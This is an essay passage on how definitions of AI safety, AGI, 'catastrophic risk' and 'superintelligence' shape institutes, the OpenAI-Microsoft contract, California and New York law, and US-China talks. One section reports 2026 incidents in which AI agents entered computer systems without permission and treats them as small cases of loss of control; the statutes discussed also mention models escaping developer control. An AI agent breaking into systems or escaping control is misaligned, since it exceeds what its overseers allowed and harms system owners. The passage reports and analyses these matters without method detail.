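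A funder could test definitions of AI safety in a similar way. It could send each researcher one of two calls for proposals, chosen at random and identical except that one defined safety broadly and the other narrowly, then compare who applied and what they proposed. Finding out which call prevented more harm would take much longer.

### When AI agents break in

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out sequences of actions on their own) entered real computer systems without permission. One incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" in August.

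The Catastrophic Conception treats the harm as both enormous and in the future. The break-ins have already done harm, and it fell far short of a catastrophe. But they are also small examples of what many people who study catastrophic risk fear, an AI system that acts outside the limits people set for it.

This supports the claim that present and catastrophic harms are continuous. It also weakens step 4, because researchers who worry about loss of control can now study it in existing systems, and have less need to argue that their results will apply to future ones. A defender of a separate field could accept all of this, because the continuity is between small and large losses of control. It doesn't show that specialists in hiring bias or privacy would be better at preventing either.

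### What counts as harm?

The Safety Conception depends on the word "harm", which people also define in different ways. Engineers who design aircraft or power stations have traditionally tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure to include other harms when the technology is AI, especially the ways it can reinforce social injustice.

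Fearnley and Habli call this "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Safety has come to include new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and existential risk, and milder harms, such as the anxiety a chatbot may cause. Both sides in the dispute over AI safety have widened the word's meaning beyond the engineers' standard.

*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, starts its history elsewhere, with a community that worried about human extinction and adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. The community hoped to gain legitimacy by also covering problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some members later began to say "AI existential safety" because they found the broader phrase had become too diluted.

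Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the widening is progress. It may encourage companies to state exactly which harms they have considered and why they find the remaining risk acceptable, but it may also give one field too much to do. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti compared it to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that their definition only places such problems in one field, and that funders can still rank them. To rank them, someone would have to compare an unfair job rejection with a small chance of a deadly pandemic, which is a moral judgement as well as a technical one.

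### A definition that leaves values out

A definition can serve a practical purpose without implying that the thing it defines is good. For example, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people can address in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more areas, as the user expects.

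A program that helps a fraudster empty pensioners' bank accounts could meet this definition. Gabriel and colleagues argue separately that a good assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. If they had included this requirement in the definition, all AI assistants would trivially take society's interests into account, and the fraudster's program wouldn't be an assistant. Readers might have been suspicious, since most of the authors worked for Google, which makes AI assistants.

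Leaving values out also lets people agree on which programs to discuss even if they disagree about what assistants should do. The Safety Conception doesn't offer quite the same advantage, because two people who disagree about whether a chatbot's political slant is harmful may also disagree about whether research on reducing it is safety research. Under this definition, a project that aims to reduce harm counts as safety research even if it fails.

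### Two institutes change their names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI.

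The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work wouldn't change. But Fearnley and Habli report that the institute had earlier counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The new boundary doesn't match any of the three conceptions. It includes fraud, which the Catastrophic Conception would exclude because fraud is a present and usually small harm, and it excludes bias, which the Safety Conception would include.

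The institute continued to study unintended harm under its new name, though the name might also suggest a focus on deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing *unintended* harm, and associates it with settings where nobody is trying to make the system fail. In July 2025 the institute announced a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, getting AI systems to act as people intend.

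In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It still studied one kind of bias, since its September evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek included a measure of how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

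*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* explains the move towards "security" differently. Its author thinks the Trump administration and technology companies used the association between "AI safety" and work on racial and gender bias to dismiss other concerns, including unemployment and extinction. If he is right, the wide definition has a political drawback that Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't consider, since hostility to one part of the field can spread to the rest. This is one insider's opinion, and a government that disliked research on bias could have stopped funding it whatever the field was called. The British government excluded bias in a separate statement, which it could have made without changing the institute's name.

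## General intelligence, catastrophe and superintelligence: definitions in contracts, laws and diplomacy

According to its minister, the British institute kept doing the same work under its new name. Definitions in contracts and laws can have more direct effects. For years, money and legal rights under OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft depended on whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across a wide range of mental work. Researchers disagree about how capable it must be, at which work, and compared with which people.

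### Five families of definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats this disagreement as a problem of governance. Aguilera Briones draws on Carnap, Cappelen and Gallie rather than Haslanger, but asks her question about what we need the concept for. The proposed answer is that we need it for adjudication, because if companies and governments are going to act on an announcement that AGI has arrived, independent judges must be able to tell whether it has.

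Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they count as the achievement:

- *Performance*: the system matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks.
- *Economic substitution*: the system can do most of the work people are paid for. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI this way.
- *Levels of capability*: researchers at Google DeepMind place systems on a grid, according to how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can handle.
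- *Psychometric parity*: the system matches a well-educated adult in each of ten areas of mental ability, which come from research on human intelligence tests.
- *Skill acquisition*: the system learns unfamiliar tasks efficiently. The computer scientist François Chollet measures this with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy.

Some critics reject the search for a single definition. They think that people who disagree about intelligence often disagree about which abilities are worth having, and that more evidence about machines won't settle the disagreement.

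Aguilera Briones scores a leading definition from each family on five criteria: whether independent people could use it as a test and agree on the result; whether it requires breadth, so that nobody can choose convenient tasks afterwards; whether it states if the system must act on its own; whether it specifies a standard, such as which humans the system must match; and whether its meaning stays the same over time.

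| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric parity | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

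The performance family of definitions does worst because someone who wants to announce AGI can pick the tasks after seeing what the system does well. No family scores high on stability. Even the ARC-AGI puzzles lose marks for stability because their designers made the second version much harder than the first, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

A separate audit of the institution behind a definition records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not score this audit, because a company's interest in a definition doesn't make it false.

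The scores are the judgement of one person. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and applied them, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same results. The criteria also depend on the purpose of the definition. The table is a guide to which definitions would suit a judge. Someone who wanted to trigger precautions early would accept false alarms, as the hazard panel did, and might prefer a looser definition.

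### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be true only under the performance definitions, and only if one accepted the choice of tasks. It failed under psychometric parity because the systems knew a great deal but were very poor at storing long-term memories. DeepMind's researchers had placed such systems on the lowest general level, "emerging". The best competition entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI's second version. The economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence about how much paid work the systems could take over.

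Some of that evidence is already out of date. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported a new OpenAI model's results on the third version of the test. Humans can solve every part of it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

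The two scores show that even a definition with a precise test can leave an important question undecided. Someone has to decide whether a system may use such aids, just as an examiner decides whether to allow calculators. Allowing them makes sense if the aim is to find out what a company could do with the model, but the standard software is better for comparing models on equal terms.

### How far a definition moves a forecast

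In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. AGI here meant AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus gave August 2028 as the forecast date for "weakly general AI". That question requires a single system to complete a short list of tasks, including passing a version of the Turing test and learning an old video game.

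The definitions probably explain much of this gap of about 22 years, but the forecasters also differ. The institute recruits its panels, while anyone can join Metaculus. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

So 2050 isn't the year by which she thinks AGI more likely than not.

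Comparing two Metaculus questions is fairer, since each had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters and many of them may have answered both. The more demanding question, about the "first general AI system", also requires a machine that can assemble a model car by following instructions. Its forecast date was October 2032, about four years later than for the weaker system.

Wording can matter even when two definitions are nearly the same. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median date by which unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which the survey described in terms of *occupations*, was 2116. One would expect similar dates because an occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests people imagine different things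 when they read the two descriptions.

Forecasters want a definition that lets someone check later whether they were right. They state this aim openly, and anyone who dislikes their question can ask another. The definition does harm mainly when decision-makers see the forecast without it. A minister who reads that forecasters expect "general AI" in 2028 may start planning for mass unemployment, even though the question was about exams and a video game.

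### OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the wording of OpenAI's charter.

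OpenAI also promised in the charter that AGI would benefit all of humanity, so it had a publicly stated reason for keeping AGI out of a commercial licence. But the definition doesn't specify how to measure "most" work, or whether a system must do the work or only be able to do it. Public reports suggest that OpenAI could make the initial decision about whether a system was AGI, although it stood to gain from the answer.

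The companies reportedly agreed on a much more measurable test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, about documents OpenAI had given investors. The documents described an agreement that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was then losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

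This definition made sense as a stipulation between two companies. Investors wanted their returns before OpenAI could withdraw its technology, and profits are easier to assess than intelligence. But a company could make $100 billion from a system that only designed drugs. The contract could have used a term like "repayment date" and worked just as well. Instead, the companies used "AGI" for a private financial condition, although OpenAI's charter had already used the word in a promise to everyone.

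In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) say AI researchers should state the values that influence their work and then ask whether those values are appropriate. While the profit test was secret, outsiders could not identify the values behind it or ask whether they were appropriate. They learned of the test from a leak, and of the 2019 wording from a lawsuit seven years later.

In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) described what depended on it:

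- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other developers, would last until AGI.
- The agreement to share revenue would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Its rights to models and products would continue until 2032, even after AGI.

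OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. The panel was a reasonable way to handle that conflict, but the October announcement didn't include the definition its members would apply. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for judging whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they again didn't give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

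Under the current terms, from April 2026, much less depends on the term "AGI". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive (Microsoft 2026). OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is a natural reading of the payment terms, though the companies haven't said why they made the change or whether the panel still has a role.

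The two companies could agree to stop relying on the definition if they found it inconvenient. Others who care about OpenAI's mission can't renegotiate so easily. Musk's lawsuit alleged that OpenAI, whose mission depends on the concept of AGI, had breached a charitable trust. Yet as the trial neared its end, Drew observed in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that the concept had been present throughout but had not been discussed directly. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and OpenAI's chief scientist have since set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

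### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

Legislators have mostly avoided defining AGI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that phrase determines which risks they must cover.

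Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

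The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a common standard with California, and the final law uses California's term and thresholds instead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, on the legal news site Mondaq (April 2026), gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

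The change from 100 to 50 matched the number in California, which is useful for a company that has to obey both laws, but it wasn't based on a discovery about how AI harms people. The new number is also far below the scale of the "global catastrophes" in existential-risk research, where a common threshold is a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many people.

Setting some number helps prevent disputes over what counts. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without saying how many people that meant, so a company and a prosecutor could have argued about whether 12 deaths were enough. The separate threshold for damage matters because a cyberattack on banks or factories could be ruinous without killing anybody.

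Several serious harms still fall outside the definition. An accident that killed 50 people would fall one death short of the first threshold. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year, the cases would probably count as separate incidents. If a criminal gang used a model in a cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage, but supervised the model closely, the attack would be excluded because there was meaningful human oversight. Discrimination by a hiring program isn't on the list, however many people it affects.

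The definition also combines a precise number of casualties with a vague standard of likelihood, since "material" has no fixed percentage. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of killing 60 people in a single incident. Another is certain to kill 40 people, in ones and twos. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 60 = 0.6

for the first model and 40 for the second. If a court thought that 1 per cent was material, only the first model would pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators may have good reasons for this. Families of people who die in ordinary accidents can already sue under other laws, while a company may be unable to compensate the victims of a huge disaster. But anyone who read the list of catastrophic risks as a list of the worst dangers would be badly misled about the second model.

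California's legislators stated in the act that they wanted more transparency about models that could help with biological attacks or hacking, or escape control. The definition of "catastrophic risk" also serves developers by giving them a limited list of risks to write about. Opponents can lobby for an amendment or vote for different legislators, and courts can interpret words like "material". These are better opportunities to influence a definition than outsiders had with OpenAI's contract, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for a violation, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm don't live in California or New York. The act requires a state department to review each year whether the definitions of the models and developers it covers are out of date, but doesn't require this for the definition of "catastrophic risk".

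Aguilera Briones also applies the audit to the companies' own safety policies, which set thresholds for restricting their models. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic also certifies its own results, although it publishes reasons for its revisions and has said it hopes for independent review. A statute at least gives someone outside the company the power to object.

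### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026 the United States and China held talks about AI during a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). It said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government said it valued the American use of the term, but its statement of 26 September called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

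A "super intelligence" dialogue and an "AI" dialogue suggest different subjects. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. If officials followed him, a "super intelligence" dialogue would deal mainly with the most powerful systems and those that may come later. An "AI" dialogue could also cover fake videos, military drones and the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. An American official who wanted to keep chips off the agenda could cite the name "super intelligence", and a Chinese official who wanted to discuss them could cite "AI".

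The two statements don't explain the choice of names, so we can only guess whether either government had this in mind. Washington may simply have wanted a grander title. Diplomats also sometimes use different words on purpose so that each side can sign without conceding. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established relations between the two countries, the United States "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan, while the Chinese text uses a verb that usually means "recognise". The two governments have worked with that difference for more than 40 years.

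The same approach could be useful here, since governments don't need a shared theory of intelligence to warn each other about a runaway program. It would fail if an accident involved a system that only one side thought the talks covered. The governments could prevent this by keeping both names and listing the kinds of incident each must report, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers.

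Each government can reject the other's wording, but other countries take no part in these talks. Aguilera Briones calls these countries "definition-takers" because they regulate and buy AI according to categories that others wrote. The 19 countries in a Latin American index of AI produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. The paper doesn't recommend that they write their own standards for everything, which would be expensive. A government can adopt a foreign definition and still employ people who can examine it, publish their objections and refuse later revisions. Aguilera Briones adds that those officials should also be accountable to the public, since a ministry, like a foreign company, can choose a definition for its own benefit.
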